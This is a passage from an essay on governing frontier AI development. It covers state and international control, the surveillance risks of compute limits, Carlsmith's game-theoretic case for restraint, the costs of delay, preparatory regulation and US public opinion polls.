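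Control by one government may also alarm its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if American AI development looks threatening enough, rival states may take extreme preventive action, even if the dominance they fear isn't technically possible. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would use powerful AI with restraint. Stopping a dangerous model at home wouldn't reassure a rival that thought the US government wanted the next one for itself.

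### Countries that build no frontier models

Most governments couldn't stop Egret even if all their citizens wanted them to. Risse explains why in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. He thinks AI regulation protects human rights only where a government can enforce rules on the main developers, has enough of the technology within its jurisdiction, and is really committed to rights. In his view China lacks the commitment, the United States has failed to turn its technological power into governance, and the European Union builds too little of the technology.

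Europe's influence comes mainly from controlling access to its market, and this influence works best when officials can see what they are regulating. They see much less of how a company in California trains a model. Kenya has a smaller market and even less influence. Risse argues that countries outside the three blocs have to position themselves in relation to each, and that every choice has real drawbacks.

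A state's power over AI development doesn't depend entirely on having AI companies. The Netherlands has no leading frontier developer, but ASML's machines give it some power over how many advanced chips the world can make. Risse recommends that Europe gain influence by investing in its own models and data centres. That might work, but it would also add another competitor to the AI race.

Risse's account of China shows the problem with treating state control as the goal. China has extensive laws on data and cybersecurity, and its government can enforce them. The government has also used AI to monitor and detain Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A government with that record could meet every technical requirement for stopping a dangerous model, but few people would call that control by humanity.

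He still thinks a worldwide moratorium on frontier development would be sensible, but admits that without a theory of how to achieve one it is only "a wish". His more modest proposals include compulsory incident reports and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. The fund could pay for experts in Nairobi who understood what Egret could do, but they still couldn't stop it.

### Power that nobody gives back

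A strict worldwide limit on computing power would need a very strong enforcer, and some opponents argue that this makes the limit itself a catastrophic risk. They reject the comparison with uranium, which has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can monitor uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and these opponents know of no technical method that would identify dangerous uses while keeping nearly everyone else's work private.

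Whoever ran the system could therefore watch or cut off much ordinary activity, and would control a resource that economies and armies increasingly need. Democracy is weakening in many places, and a leader might use that power to stay in office permanently. The opponents think a permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering. They accept some export controls and some checks on chip customers, but they object that people who compare a halt with a race tend to leave out this danger.

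They are right to count it, but it varies a lot between kinds of halt. The draft treaty from MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 top chips alone, so at first its inspectors would mostly visit data centres. A halt lasting decades would be much more intrusive, because governments would have to police ever smaller clusters and also research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) in a personal capacity, finds the surveillance needed to police algorithms much scarier than anything needed to police chips.

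One reply from supporters of restraint is to give an authority a narrow mandate, so that it can allow or halt AI development but never builds AI itself. Carlsmith points out that the FAA certifies aircraft without making any, and several manufacturers still compete. He thinks this approach would work fairly well within one country.

Approving an AI is harder when rival states must agree. The evidence that Egret was safe would include many of its maker's secrets. If an international body employed Chinese reviewers, Washington would assume that the secrets had reached Beijing, and Beijing would assume the same of American reviewers. Carlsmith sees no neutral third party that both would trust. The two governments could share everything, but the leader would then lose its lead. They could also let one country judge for both, which would concentrate power, or approve nothing.

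Another reply is to distribute the power. Carlsmith mentions several independent oversight bodies and requirements for transparency. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take over much of AI security regardless of whether people approve, and he wants arrangements that distribute some of the resulting power. Otherwise, he fears, frontier AI will end up with the intelligence services or "capricious political appointees". Each additional body with a veto makes the power harder to abuse but also harder to use quickly.

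Expiry dates would reduce the risk of a halt becoming permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* sees a considerable chance that society will drift into a ban that never ends, and compares it with bans on engineering human genomes, which may never be lifted. But an expiry date can defeat the purpose of a halt, because if the limit on training lapsed after five years, companies could start again whether or not anyone had made AI safer. It would be better for the authority's powers to expire unless legislatures voted to renew them, and to plan for what would happen to the chips if legislatures refused.

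LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* records that a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26 after the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. Winter and Bullock think the government was apparently punishing the company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation. The judge could protect Anthropic because the United States has independent courts. No court has similar power over the United States and China acting together, which is the case where a worldwide regime would most need such a check.

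### When restraint is worth trying

Carlsmith supports restraint in principle. He writes that if people need more time to make AI safe and won't take it, their plan for those cases amounts to dying. But he doubts whether particular kinds of restraint would work or do more good than harm.

A company can restrain itself by using its lead to work on safety or by dropping out of the race. Neither needs anyone's agreement or gives anyone new power. But a two-month lead allows only two months of safety work, and dropping out doesn't stop competitors from creating the same danger. Carlsmith therefore wants governments to step in, and he is more hopeful about national rules than international ones. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that its work met clear safety standards, which is far stricter than any rule his employer now faces.

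Carlsmith thinks the situation between countries could be closer to a "stag hunt" than to the prisoner's dilemma people often assume. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, so a country with a racing rival has good reason to race. But if neither races, the chance falls to 10%.

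A country whose rival was waiting would then raise the risk from 10% to 50% by racing. In return, it would get to shape the world if humanity survived. Suppose it values that outcome at 1, extinction at 0 and a world shared with its rival at v. Then

value of racing = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

value of waiting = 0.9 × v

Waiting is better if v is more than about 0.56, so even a government that strongly preferred its own supremacy might choose to wait.

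The governments have to believe numbers like these, and they may not. A leader who thought the risk of extinction was 1% would probably race regardless. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage. Carlsmith's example shows that assuming the other side will race can cause a race, though it doesn't show that a deal is likely.

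He expects a large coalition to be able to hold back dangerous AI for a few years by controlling chips, but doubts it could do so for decades. He also warns that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, a risk he thinks writers on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit. He prefers a check at every new level of capability, with a realistic way to pass it, over one long pause. This resembles companies' own scaling policies, except that someone other than the company would do the checking.

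Political will is the first obstacle, and Carlsmith thinks people give up on it too easily. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But they did so after countries had been invaded, so the comparison is better evidence that governments can act on this scale than that they will act in time.

### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in tens of millions of preventable deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2026. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they should usually want a delay of a few years at most.

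Even a very high risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself justify a long wait on this view. It also matters how quickly waiting reduces the risk. For a delay of one year, a simplified version is

chance of a good outcome = (1 − risk of dying while waiting) × (1 − risk from AI after waiting)

Carlsmith puts an average person's risk of dying in a given year at 0.75%, based on 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom uses 2.5%, assuming people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith uses a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% today, so going ahead now gives an 80% chance of a good outcome.

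| Whose survival | If a year's wait cuts the AI risk to 18.5% | If it cuts it only to 19.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with Carlsmith's figure | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| A person, with Bostrom's figure | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Civilisation | 81.4% | 80.4% |

Any result above 80% favours waiting. Civilisation should wait in both cases. If Bostrom's figure is right, an average person should wait in neither. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission, and he expects early safety research to reduce the risk fast enough to justify waiting at least a few years.

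The calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would end these risks almost at once, which favors the case for speed. It also assumes that a halt would delay all medical progress, but MIRI's draft would allow exceptions for medical technology, and existing models could still help researchers look for drugs. On the other hand, the world could become more dangerous during a pause if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

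A patient who will die next year can't make up for a delay later, so people who want a halt owe that patient a better answer than a promise about future generations. But a careless developer might also kill that patient. Nobody can measure whether a year of research has cut the risk by half a percentage point or by five, so the formula is no use for setting a timetable. It is more useful for answering a demand for near certainty. Carlsmith objects to halts that would end only with something like a formal proof, because at some point another year of waiting would do more harm than it prevented.

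### Preparing to act without acting yet

Winter and Bullock would avoid most of these drawbacks by not imposing strict limits yet, a position they call "radical optionality". Bullock (2026) describes it as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while governments build the capacity to regulate very advanced AI competently if it arrives.

Winter and Bullock want to avoid slowing innovation, but they would let governments spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They want companies to report to the government and submit to audits, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and agencies to hire more experts than they currently need. They also want governments to help companies protect their model weights from foreign spies.

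They leave out broader emergency powers, even though these would allow the fastest response, because they worry about the state becoming too powerful. They also want a law to stop officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. They think a government can get much better at testing models without getting much better at threatening its citizens. This is mostly convincing for testing and hiring, but less so for the flexible rules they also favour, because an agency that can quickly change which models a law covers could do so to help a friend.

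Winter and Bullock's position is still reactive towards developers, because it lets development continue by default. No company would have to slow down, or show that its next model was safe, until it became clear that regulation was needed. They also write that the federal government "should react" instead of predicting, but that line is about when Congress should override state AI laws, so it is weaker evidence of their position towards developers.

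Winter and Bullock's proposals would prepare the state in advance, which could make a large difference. An existing authority might act within months of a threshold being crossed, whereas building one first could take years, while AI capability kept growing. Preparation can't eliminate the delay, but a licence, a speed limit or a halt would each require it. Winter and Bullock reasonably ask supporters of stricter rules to back their proposals too.

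The weakness of a strategy for keeping options open is that some options disappear while governments prepare, as Barnett warns. A government could have excellent experts and a clear legal mandate and still not know where the chips are. Winter and Bullock's proposals would protect model weights from theft, but they don't include a register of chips. The strategy should probably include one, since officials can't halt training they can't find.

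### What the public has agreed to

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people signed it. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were proceeding without broad public consent.

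The Statement requires more than an ordinary burden of proof, because a developer who convinced every scientist would still have to convince the public. It doesn't specify which public, how large a majority would be needed, or who would ask. A majority could also approve something that a minority considers a threat to their lives. The Statement's 71,000 signatures can't settle these issues because the signers were self-selected.

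Polls are better evidence, and two in the United States found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. In September, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

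Questions about regulation are more sensitive to wording. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) offered three answers, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough "or not", and 74% said it wasn't. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that when voters had to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, even if they wanted both, eight in ten chose the careful approach.

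Wanting AI to go slower is also different from wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A commenter under plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes the Statement organisers' own poll, in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Both polls can be right, since a person might want better chatbots but no superintelligence. But neither shows that people would accept chip inspections, limits on research, or a longer wait for a new cancer drug.

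Most Americans favor restraint on AI, but no particular person or body yet has majority support to impose it. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation or act independently, voters split 51% to 49%.

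The November 2026 midterm elections couldn't supply one. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres were prominent in major races, but few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

The campaign shows that AI had become an election issue. We can't tell from the result whether voters preferred a licence, a speed limit or a halt, because the candidates also stood for many other things. The nurse in Nairobi had no say in the election because only Americans could vote.
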